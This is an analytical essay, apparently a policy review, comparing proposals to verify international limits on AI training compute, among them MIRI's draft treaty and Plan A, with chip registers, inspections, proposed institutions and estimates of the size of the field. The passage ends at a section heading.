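*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty that sets two limits on new training runs. (Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task.) Runs above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, are illegal. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The draft is stricter than the reference rule, which allows a large run if the state declares it. People could keep using existing models, including some trained above the Strict Threshold, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit so low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

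The draft also bans keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the ban would affect small companies and university laboratories as well as large developers. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. A legal unmonitored cluster would therefore be nearly useless for a prohibited run, but its owner could easily skip approval for a smaller run that requires it.

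Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would look for existing chips using supply-chain records, compulsory reports, power data, whistleblowers and inspections. Scher and colleagues reject two easier options. Monitoring only new chips would leave existing ones unmonitored, and the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Voluntary registration would fail because each government would assume that the other was hiding some chips.

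On the day it took effect, the agreement would need:

- a register of existing chips that both governments believe
- monitored facilities with room for every cluster above the limit
- inspectors with continuous physical access, who can tell inference from training
- tracking of new chips from the factory onwards
- a technical body to coordinate the checks, and an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, to govern the agreement
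- export controls, and agreed ways to put pressure on countries that stay outside
- a list of approved methods for the training that remains legal.

This list omits tamper-resistant functions on the chips because the member states would develop them later. With those functions in place, the states would need fewer inspections and could allow a wider range of uses. Countries outside the agreement matter because Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stop.

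No register could enforce the Strict Threshold by itself. About 80 chips running for a year reach 10^24 FLOP, which is 0.0004 per cent of the 20 million chips that Fist estimates exist. But a verifier doesn't have to catch every such run to prevent superintelligence, since models above the threshold are already in use. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 8,000 chips for a year, or 0.04 per cent of the stock. Detecting a run of that size would still be very hard, but the hundredfold gap gives the verifier some margin for error.

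Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian government. Verification could also leak sensitive information. They accept these risks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

They also admit that a state that openly left the agreement could use existing chips to start a large training run quickly. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might delay that run by a decade or more, but would make the agreement harder to accept. In November 2025 they thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but expected it to become less reliable as chips spread, governments built secret facilities and developers learned to get more capability from less computing.

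### Limits on research

According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same assurance, the verifier would have to cut the minimum size of the clusters it monitors to a third every year. The limit of 16 chips would shrink to a single chip after about two and a half years. After a little over four years, a developer could match a 10^24 FLOP run using only 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which runs need no approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

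The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable or undermine the verification methods. It exempts safe, specialised applications such as self-driving cars. In June 2026 MIRI published a separate paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, on ways to check compliance with such limits.

Research lacks most of the properties that make compute convenient to check. A new algorithm can fit in a notebook, and inspectors can't count unpublished ideas the way they count chips leaving a factory. A conversation between two researchers in an office leaves no power readings or network traffic to analyse. The same improvement in training might serve a self-driving car or a general model, so the verifier may have to judge what the researchers intended.

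To verify limits on research, Scher and colleagues would rely mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had suggested hundreds to thousands. Interviewing 10,000 people twice a year would mean about 80 interviews every working day. An inspectorate could manage that, but the interviews would reveal little if researchers could lie convincingly.

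Another technical check applies to runs between the two thresholds, which may use only approved methods. An unfamiliar algorithm in one of these runs would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. This would catch only careless cheats, because careful ones would save the discovery for a run that inspectors didn't know about.

Monitoring compute may also restrain research indirectly, if researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. In 2025, MIRI catalogued the compute behind some important innovations. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published the day after the plan, lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if governments limited large experiments. The less progress would slow, the more a research ban would have to depend on what people tell inspectors.

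### Plan A and its hidden 1 per cent

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan's text, describes the verification in three steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and then move almost all of them to licensed data centres called *whitesites*, which each side's auditors may inspect.

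Companies would continue to train and sell models at these sites, under a capability ceiling that both governments would raise at the same rate. Some data centres would only run finished models. Engineers would make these hard to use for training, for instance by removing the fast links between racks and re-running samples of the output. The deal would therefore need from the start auditors in chip factories, a nearly complete map of existing chips, enough whitesites to hold them, monitoring equipment that both sides had inspected, and capability tests that both accepted. MIRI's draft needs no capability tests to enforce its training thresholds, because they are set in numbers of operations.

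Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives about 99 per cent as the share of world AI compute that owners would have to declare and fit with equipment. The lower figure probably comes from the plan's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes in a comment on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post. The supplement estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute if it started a year before the deal. (This is an 80 per cent confidence interval, and assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently but gets no unambiguous evidence of the diversion.)

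Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5 per cent figure to China's own chips, which is a much stronger claim. If China owned a tenth of the world's compute and hid 1.4 per cent of the world total, it would be hiding 14 per cent of its own, and American auditors would see only 86 per cent of Chinese compute.

The same reader puts the median estimate for a hidden project at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would pass MIRI's Strict Threshold in 28 minutes. Under MIRI's draft, such a project could overtake everyone else, because they would have stopped. Plan A can accept more hidden compute because it expects the legal projects to stay ahead.

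Their argument depends on how much a shortage of compute slows down an *intelligence explosion*, the rapid progress that might follow once AI systems do AI research themselves. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenth of the compute makes it 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relation holds for a second factor of ten, then with 1 per cent of the compute it would be

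6 × 6 = 36 times slower,

or between about 12 and 64 times slower using the ends of the interval. A transition that took unrestricted developers six months would take the hidden project about 18 years, or anything from 6 to 32. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's own estimate as somewhat over a decade. The lower end of this range would be too short for a deal that is supposed to last until 2040.

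A hidden project could go much faster if it stole the weights of a legal model or trained its own model on the legal model's outputs. In the scenario, both governments are confident by January 2030 that they have dealt with weight theft. The AI Futures Project says the date doesn't matter much, but that the plan partly depends on the two sides eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. Good weight security therefore has to be ready too, even though it is not a verification device.

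When the reader objected that a hidden project of this size might build superintelligence, one of the plan's authors replied that the estimate did not yet account for detection. The author added that the plan expands legal compute and holds back algorithmic progress because algorithms spread to hidden projects but compute does not. This answer is reasonable as long as the deal lasts. But Tom Davidson, another critic, calls the extra compute "dry tinder", because a government could quickly redirect it to forbidden research if the deal broke down. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of the plan that limited compute would be easier to enforce.

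### What each plan needs beforehand

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every cluster of more than 16 H100s or equivalent, in as many countries as possible | 98.5 to 99 per cent of AI compute |
| Devices | Few at first; tamper-resistant functions on chips later | Monitoring equipment at the whitesites; refitted data centres that can only do inference |
| Inspectors | Continuous physical access to chips; interviews with researchers | Each side's auditors at the other's whitesites and in chip factories |
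| Preparation time | No fixed period; first checks rely on physical access | One to two years for the technology |
| Who does the preparation | Intelligence and police agencies find the chips; member states develop the later devices | Researchers and companies, some with grants, before governments agree |

The one to two years in the table come from Astral Codex Ten, whose author had recently recommended grants to organisations building the technology. Friedman reports that the people behind the plan are less optimistic. They concede that many essential systems do not exist yet, and that core work on physical inspection, large-scale monitoring, trustworthy reporting and protection against *side channels* (unintended leaks of information, for example through power use) has not started or is not on track. Friedman also notes that the story goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement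 in about three years.

Wiping a rack's memory regularly would make it harder to accumulate the results of secret training. But in an early test at Amodo, proving that the memory was empty took about 24 hours and still left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping permanent storage outside the racks might cut this to less than an hour, but that would be a different system, which somebody would still have to build and test.

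Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* proposes a faster schedule, taking key components from "not started" or "not on track" to tested within 18 months. By then, a complete system would be running in a working data centre, and a competent team would have been paid to try to break it. The company calls this only one step, since engineers would still have to turn the pilot into a design that others could copy. One to two years therefore seems plausible for a tested pilot, but optimistic for equipment ready to install in 99 per cent of the world's AI compute.

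AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues against waiting for new technology. It proposes *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors get broad physical access to the leading AI companies and can read their internal messages and work logs. These records would also help verify limits on research, because they contain plans and experimental results. But each government would have to expose its companies' secrets to its main rival, and inspectors inside known companies would not find a secret military project elsewhere. MIRI's draft is closer to this approach than Plan A is, since it also uses human access to make up for missing devices.

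Neither plan has a body in place that is responsible for the advance work. MIRI's technical body and Executive Council would be part of the agreement, so they could not prepare for its first day unless governments created them early. Scher and colleagues suggest immediate steps for various actors, and MIRI has begun some of the research itself, including a June 2026 working paper that describes a near-term system for checking how chips are used. The AI Futures Project plans to do some of the remaining work, invites others to get in touch, and is considering prizes for useful research. Prizes could attract good researchers but would not oblige them to deliver a working system to two governments.

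### Objections to Plan A

Friedman's main objection is that monitoring can show whether a state is complying but cannot give it a reason to keep complying when its leaders, technology or relative power change. This is largely right, although the risk of getting caught makes secret cheating less attractive. Verification does much less to stop a state from leaving openly, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their own plan.

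Plan A offers both countries reasons to stay in the agreement. China would escape a race that it is losing, and both would share in very rapid economic growth. Plan A also includes a threat it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, within the other side's reach. Friedman answers that a government could be tempted to seize or destroy such exposed sites during a false alarm. He also argues that Washington would find it hardest to accept the things that would attract Beijing, access to algorithms and time to catch up. Better monitoring equipment wouldn't settle that disagreement.

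According to Friedman, members of the Plan A team individually give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, that would be about 6 per cent a year. In a follow-up post, the team partly concedes the political objection, saying that it knows much more about AI than about politics. It asks for research on how the Chinese Communist Party would view the deal and how often comparable agreements have declined.

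Friedman also rejects the description of the system as "trustless". Each government would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules for classifying work and the bodies that settle disputes. Engineers can reduce some of this dependence, as the Berkeley gateway does by letting each side watch what the other's equipment sends. The first chip count is harder to fix, because any chips missing from it will also be missing from every later calculation until somebody finds them or they wear out.

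He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Scher and colleagues also propose to reach their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Baker's nuclear cases support this approach, since every strong system he studied grew out of a weaker one. Working in stages would also give engineers time to test their tools. The danger is that more chips and better algorithms spread during the early stages.

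*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but includes no decision procedures. Governments would need these procedures even with a good detector. Kimpson's power monitor gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Somebody would have to decide which ones justified a visit and what to do if the prover refused it.

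The outcome would also depend on how the people making those decisions behave. In some of the failures that Plan A describes, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or a leader dismisses the warning. The threat of losing data centres may deter a deliberate cheat, but it does little about an official who sincerely interprets ambiguous evidence in their own side's favour. Similarly, in 1959 American and Soviet scientists drew opposite conclusions from the same seismic measurements. A promise from officials to be truthful would not help much, because a rival can't check it. The two governments could leave less room for self-serving judgments by agreeing, before anyone is under suspicion, which readings entitle the verifier to an inspection.

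## Who might take responsibility: the proposals of 2026

Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement both need equipment and procedures that somebody would have to prepare before the first inspection. During 2026, leaders of AI companies and then more than a thousand of their employees said publicly that there was no way yet to hold rivals to a slower pace. By the end of November, there were proposals for an American consortium, research programmes at two US agencies, a team inside a British institute, and joint work between American and Chinese researchers.

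### AI companies and their employees ask for the tools

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that a slightly slower pace would help society get AI right, but would take some coordination. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he wished Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years were right, rather than his own of one or two. In remarks that Milton quotes, Amodei said he could not just choose the slower timeline, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

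Statements like these commit a company to little. An executive who offers to slow down if rivals do the same can continue at full speed as long as nobody can check the rivals. A working verification system would show how many of these offers were sincere. Milton also points out that one American developer slowing down alone might considerably reduce the overall pace, so the lack of an agreement is not a complete excuse.

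In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. On 28 July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which soon had more than 1,300 signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and said that the world does not have those tools today.

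The 2023 letter demanded a verifiable pause without explaining how anyone would verify it. The 2026 letter asks for the missing tools, which is more useful because a government can start developing them before anyone agrees to slow down. However, it addresses the US government as a whole. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where Tim Fist works, complains that the letter's wording is general enough to cover many different policies.

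### What "pacing" would ask a verifier to check

In August IFP published its own interpretation, in which governments and companies would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster than it does now. IFP recommends preparing to slow down, but not slowing down yet.

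This kind of pacing is harder to verify than the reference rule because the verifier has to know the purpose of the operations as well as their number. One of IFP's examples is a rule allowing reinforcement learning only to make a model better aligned with people's intentions, and IFP accepts that this may be impossible to verify even in principle.

Verification technology matters to IFP because it widens the choice of agreements. A reliable international deal today would probably require governments to inspect data centres on a large scale or shut them down. "Pacing" could then turn into pausing, because it is much easier to check that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted work. A company that wants to keep selling AI under a treaty therefore has good reason to help pay for better tools. Campaigners for a complete halt need them less, which is consistent with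 MIRI's heavy reliance on inspectors.

IFP also thinks the United States may be able to enforce rules on its own companies without new technology, by threatening legal action. But this would restrain American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue.

### An American consortium

According to IFP, no organisation has a mandate to ensure that verification technology is ready to deploy if governments need it soon. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium (AIVEC) made up of government, AI companies and philanthropists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's office for testing advanced AI, would lead it jointly with industry.

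AIVEC would first decide what its members want to be able to verify, and by when. It would then plan the development of each technology, give grants to technical teams and check that they were on schedule. Engineers need somebody to decide what should be verified. Amodo says it is waiting for companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, because some of its tools would support several rules while others would work for only one. A small company that guesses wrong could spend a year on a device that no treaty needs.

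Choosing the deadline would be difficult. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 19 months after IFP's report. IFP also cites a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. If AIVEC planned for 2028, it would have to concentrate on inspections and on devices that engineers can add to existing data centres, because new chip designs take at least two years to reach most of the world's compute and would arrive too late to help much. With a deadline of 2032, it could work on new chip designs as well.

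Testbeds come early in the plan because small teams cannot afford the hardware. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes perhaps tens of millions. AIVEC would ask AI companies and cloud providers to donate equipment and let researchers tamper with it and break it, which researchers normally cannot do with chips they rent from a cloud company.

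**Prizes** would come in two forms. The simpler form would pay anyone who solved a well-defined problem, such as detecting AI training from a data centre's power and activity readings when the operator is trying to disguise it. US law already allows agencies to run such competitions with private money.

Another possible target is faster zero-knowledge proofs. The industry-funded ZPrize competitions paid out more than $4 million for speeding up this kind of cryptography, and achieved average speedups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, with up to 150 times in one category. An 11.3-fold speedup would cut the 18-day proof for 2,000 tokens to about 38 hours, and a 150-fold speedup would cut it to just under three hours. A busy chip can produce 2,000 tokens in about a second, so even a 150-fold speedup would leave proofs far too slow for checking a whole data centre.

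The larger prize would be an adversarial competition, which Lucid Computing and others are already developing:

1. AI companies and governments describe agreements they might want in future.
2. Teams from national AI institutes, companies and elsewhere submit verification systems, and judges look for weaknesses on paper.
3. Each of the best teams gets a small cluster, using less than a megawatt, and runs real AI work on it.
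4. The teams make mock agreements, for example that everyone may run models but nobody may pre-train one.
5. Teams win money for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that somebody else broke it.

By Scher and Thiergart's power figures, a cluster of nearly one megawatt would hold about 800 H100s, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks at the speed assumed earlier. A team could therefore actually break the reference rule at its lowest proposed threshold, and the others could try to detect the violation. This would be a much better test than recordings from one chip. IFP warns that no competition will produce attacks as strong as a major government's. Teams are also unlikely to blackmail an employee or plant a backdoor in a chip factory, so the judges would consider such attacks on paper.

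**A pilot data centre** would then combine the parts. Prizes and testbeds might produce a good network tap and a good power sensor without showing that the two work together at a reasonable cost. IFP expects engineers would need a series of pilots to get this right, and wants American intelligence agencies to test the system by trying to evade it.

IFP proposes building a separate data centre to protect model weights from theft, because verification equipment gives spies and hackers more ways in. It cites RAND's estimate that a secure centre for running models would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at a larger scale. A verifiable data centre would have different equipment, so these figures are only a rough guide to its cost.

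### DARPA, the NSF and the rest of the problem

IFP also wants two government agencies to start their own programmes, because it considers the work urgent and too far from profitable for industry to do alone. DARPA would build complete prototypes that let AI companies prove how they are using their chips without exposing secrets. The National Science Foundation (NSF) would fund the underlying science. The NSF has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, a scheme for technical problems that universities and companies struggle to solve, so it could support verification without a new vote in Congress.

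IFP's precedent for the DARPA programme is Project Vela, which it describes as a project to verify compliance with the 1963 test ban. Vela is an even better precedent than this description suggests, because the government began funding it before the treaty, to develop tools it might need later.

Running AIVEC, DARPA and the NSF in parallel makes sense while nobody knows which methods will work. But IFP would spread other parts of the problem even more widely. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres, using satellites, informants, intercepted messages and records of chip supplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, would keep a register of AI chips. Each office suits its task, but AIVEC could not give orders to any of them. AIVEC could develop taps that worked well and meet all its own goals while the search for hidden sites failed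 and a rival trained a model in secret. The IAEA's early inspections had the same weakness.

The White House could reduce this problem by making one person responsible for all the parts. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department lead on advanced AI. Commerce contains CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, so its secretary could be responsible for the monitoring tools and the chip register, though not for the intelligence agencies.

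Two other features of AIVEC may cause trouble. Industry would help lead it, so the companies under inspection would have a say in what inspectors can measure. It would be hard to do without their cooperation, because they own the hardware and understand it best, so an outside red team would be important. Foreign governments may also trust the tools less because the US government helped to make them. IFP concedes this, but argues that starting quickly matters more than international support. That is reasonable for a first prototype, but not for equipment that Chinese officials would have to allow into their data centres. AIVEC could avoid some expensive redesign by showing its plans to Chinese engineers early.

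### A general manager

IFP mentions that philanthropists could set up AIVEC without the government, following the "general manager" model. The term comes from Ransohoff's essay on orphaned problems, where it means a person who feels accountable for solving the whole problem, as D. A. Henderson did for smallpox.

A general manager for AI verification would start from the system a treaty needs and keep asking which part was furthest behind. If network taps were nearly ready but nobody could count the chips already in use, the manager would move money and people to counting chips. A privately funded manager could also start within weeks, and might be able to work with Chinese researchers more easily than an American agency could.

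Henderson, however, had the backing of the World Health Organization. A private manager for verification would have no power to make a chipmaker share a design, to see what intelligence agencies know about hidden sites, or to learn which agreements diplomats are considering. IFP also expects government involvement to be crucial, because officials could bring competing AI companies together, explain what a treaty would need to verify, and give others confidence that the technology is practical.

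Under the ownership test, donors could give a general manager a budget and a deadline, and dismiss a manager who failed. Donors could assign the job of building and testing a system, but only governments could assign the job of making it work between two states. The model therefore suits the years before a treaty better than the treaty itself. The model would also work inside a government, if a president or minister gave one official the whole task and enough authority over the agencies involved.

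### A team in the UK's AI Security Institute

Milton wants Britain to take the lead, beginning with a verification team in its AI Security Institute. The team would do its own research, fund other British groups and represent the country in technical discussions abroad. Milton says verification suffers from a first-mover problem and a bystander effect, because many people want the tools but each waits for somebody else to build them. An institute with a strong reputation could break this pattern by going first. The AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

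Under the proposal, the institute would first review existing pilots, including Amodo's. The review would require no grants and could lead to a published paper. The institute would also ask Anthropic and OpenAI which verification projects they most want to see, then offer early grants, perhaps together with ARIA, the government's research funding agency. In 2027, governments and companies would run joint experiments modelled on the American–Soviet experiment of 1988, and Britain would put verification on the agenda of that year's AI summit in Geneva. Milton thinks a £10 million project would be enough to put Britain ahead of other countries.

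The plan would probably bring work to Milton's own company. His proposal is also not entirely independent of the American one, since IFP thanks both Milton and Baker for comments on its report.

Britain has some advantages as a host. It has no leading AI developer of its own to protect, apart from the British operations of Google DeepMind, and it is trying to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring and regulating AI, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). China may not see Britain as an honest broker. Milton's team would rely on the National Cyber Security Centre, which belongs to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency and a close partner of its American counterpart. The centre's experts would be very good at finding weaknesses in a monitoring device, so a Chinese official might not want to install one they had worked on.

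On 24 October the British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, and does not mention verification of international agreements. The announcement does not require the institute to spend any of the money on verification, though it might choose to, perhaps as part of its work on standards. £10 million would be only about a twelfth of the total.

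The same package shows that Britain can give an AI problem an owner when it wants to. It includes £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the Budget that followed confirmed the institute's £120 million and added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. The laboratory and the unit each have a defined job and their own budget. The closest thing to verification in the package is a £60 million addition to a scheme for buying new technology, which HM Treasury says will cover AI security and assurance as well as health and care. A company like Amodo could conceivably sell to that scheme, although "assurance" usually means showing customers and regulators that a system is safe rather than showing a rival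 government that a treaty is being kept.

### American and Chinese researchers, and their governments

In April the Berkeley workshop found essentially no research community for treaty verification in mainland China. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Western and Chinese AI experts together, published a paper by twelve authors from both sides. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines past cooperation between the two countries and how broad goals for governing AI can become specific, checkable claims. It presents *oversight-based*, *proof-based* and *infrastructure-based* verification as complementary approaches.

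Many of the methods proposed since 2020 would fit under these headings. Inspections and staff interviews are forms of oversight. Signed statements from chips and re-run samples of training are closer to proof, while network taps, power sensors and tamper-proof enclosures are infrastructure. A real system would combine them, since a proof about a training run is of little use if the prover can disconnect the device that recorded it.

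The paper is a clear improvement on the situation in April, because Chinese scholars are now helping to write about verification and not just reading American proposals. It is weaker evidence that Chinese engineers are working on verification, since two of the Chinese authors, Wang Dong and Lu Chuanying, are specialists in international relations. Shih and colleagues consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, but say practical arrangements need more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. They aim to support dialogue, so they do not assign that work to anyone.

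The United States and China have a channel in which they could assign responsibility for verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls AI talks one of the most important results of the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing. China announced the talks as a formal outcome, but the United States at first issued no matching statement. After the presidents' September summit, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

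Neither is a commitment to develop verification. An incident channel lets one government tell the other about an accident, but the other still has to take its word for what happened. It is uncertain whether officials have discussed verification in the dialogue itself. Asia Society lists verification among the concerns that could make talks on AI safety fragile, alongside access, security and relative advantage.

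IFP suggests starting modestly, with American and Chinese officials discussing which technologies they might use and whether they would inspect each other or bring in a third party. They could also compare guidelines for managing automated AI research. IFP cites the safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024 as a precedent for this. Those commitments were voluntary, so they are a better precedent for writing shared guidelines than for checking compliance.

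Other countries would also have to take part, because developers in the United States and China use large amounts of computing power abroad. The White House has claimed that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand through a cloud service. An inspector who could visit only American and Chinese territory would have missed that run. IFP therefore wants the ten members of an international network of AI institutes to work on verification with other countries that have such institutes, including China.

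### Which proposals have been adopted

The table applies the ownership test to the four candidates that might develop the tools before a treaty.

| Candidate | Mandate | Budget | Deadline | Who would answer for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIVEC | Make verification tools ready to deploy; other offices look for hidden sites and track chips | No total proposed; government, industry and donors would contribute | AIVEC would set its own | CAISI and industry jointly |
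| Privately funded general manager | Whatever the donors assign, without authority over governments | Depends on donors | Donors could set one | The manager, to the donors |
| DARPA programme | Build complete prototypes | None specified | None specified | DARPA, to Congress and the Pentagon |
| UK team | Research, grants and international discussions | £10 million to start | Joint experiments in 2027 | The institute and its ministers |

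AIVEC comes closest, because its job would be to have working technology ready by a set date. A named director who had to explain any delay to Congress would make it stronger. The UK team has the most definite timetable, but its 2027 experiments could succeed without producing a system that two governments could use.

None of the four is known to have been set up. IFP recommended AIVEC, its prizes and pilot data centre, and the DARPA and NSF programmes in August, and it is uncertain whether any agency has acted on them since. Britain has given its institute more money but has not announced a verification team. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk but have not publicly agreed to develop anything together.

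IFP's recommendation that Congress pass the Chip Security Act has progressed further, and by early December the Act was close to becoming law. It would still leave no one responsible for checking what chips compute.

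## How much capacity exists, compared with what a treaty would need

In August 2026 Milton estimated that only about 15 engineers worldwide were working full time on AI verification. He counted fewer than a dozen projects, of which fewer than three had more than five full-time staff. He put total spending to date on technical research for international coordination at under £15 million, and thought it could be as low as £5–10 million.

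Fist gave a higher figure in his Center for Humane Technology interview. He put the number of people on the engineering side at "definitely less than 50". He had no rigorous estimate, but was fairly sure he had dealt with basically all of them. IFP writes that "barely 50 people" work on technical verification, and calls that count optimistic.

These numbers can all be right, because Milton counts full-time engineers, whereas Fist's wording would include a chip designer who spends one day a week on the problem. But the three estimates are not independent, because Fist works at IFP and Milton commented on its report. Milton's figures for staff and money are consistent with each other. If an engineer costs £200,000 a year including equipment, 15 of them cost £3 million a year, so £5–10 million would pay for two or three years. That is plausible for a field whose first detailed design appeared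 in 2023.

Both organisations also want this work funded, and the case for funding is stronger if the field is tiny. But the estimates would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Even if Milton has missed nine engineers out of every ten, there are still only 150. In the 1960s, Project Vela spent about $20 million a year on seismology, roughly what AI verification has received in total, and prices have risen about tenfold since then.

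The counts leave out some relevant people. Nobody outside government can count staff on classified programmes, and Fist says DARPA already has relevant research under way. Nvidia's engineers built a location tool for commercial customers, so they probably aren't counted either. Policy researchers are a separate and possibly larger group, since the Oxford report alone had 27 authors. Fist also says many thousands of people work on problems such as whether an attacker can extract a chip's secret key. Few work on treaties now, but they could start within months if paid, so the field could grow much faster than its present size suggests.

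### Where the figure of 10,000 inspections comes from

Fist estimates that 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence about the location of 20 million AI chips, and says the figure comes from recent modelling. The figure matches a method that he and Grunewald set out in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), which uses the same sampling formula as Shavit's design. If 10,000 of the 20 million chips are missing, inspectors need about 4,600 random checks for a 90 per cent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. The method requires this chance of detection in every six-month period, so inspectors need about 9,200 checks a year. The paper's rule of thumb, inspecting one chip in every 2,000 each year, gives exactly 10,000.

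So the 90 per cent refers to noticing a loss of 10,000 chips or more, and a smaller loss could easily escape. That was a sensible target in 2023, when the aim was to stop smugglers from supplying a large Chinese cluster. It is too loose for the reference rule. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips can perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month, so they could finish six such runs in the half-year that inspectors have to notice that they are gone. A stricter target raises the number of checks quickly:

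| Missing chips to notice | Time allowed | Checks a year, for 20 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Six months | 9,200 |
| 10,000 | One month | 55,000 |
| 1,000 | Six months | 92,000 |
| 1,000 | One month | 553,000 |

The number also grows with the stock. If the world had 40 million chips, every figure in the last column would double.

A more serious limitation is that inspectors can only draw chips from a register, so they would never check a chip that was left off it. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given even odds that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. The later estimate is about eleven times that figure, which shows how little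 anyone knows about where chips are. If all 140,000 had been on a register, about 330 random checks would have had a 90 per cent chance of turning up at least one missing chip. Checking a register is therefore much easier than compiling a complete one.

The cheapest version of the scheme also works much better against smugglers than against a state. Owners would post the selected chips at short notice to one of 30 American trade offices, where an official would scan the serial number and look for tampering. CNAS allows under ten minutes of staff time per chip. Based on its cost figures, 10,000 checks a year would cost about $12.8 million, including about $10.8 million in fixed costs. The checks would cause little disruption at data centres, which already replace 10 to 100 times as many chips because of hardware failures.

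Having chips posted to inspectors works as a test for smuggling because a smuggler would struggle to get a chip out of China in time. Under a treaty with China, the chip may be in China legally, and inspectors would need to know which building it was in. A government could take a chip out of a secret cluster, post it to the inspectors and put it back when they returned it. Inspectors would have to visit the declared site, or the chip would need a trustworthy log of its own work, as in Shavit's design. They could check many chips on one visit, but they would learn less from checking 100 chips in one building than from checking one chip in each of 100 buildings, because a cheat would probably divert chips from only a few places.

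### What nuclear inspectors manage

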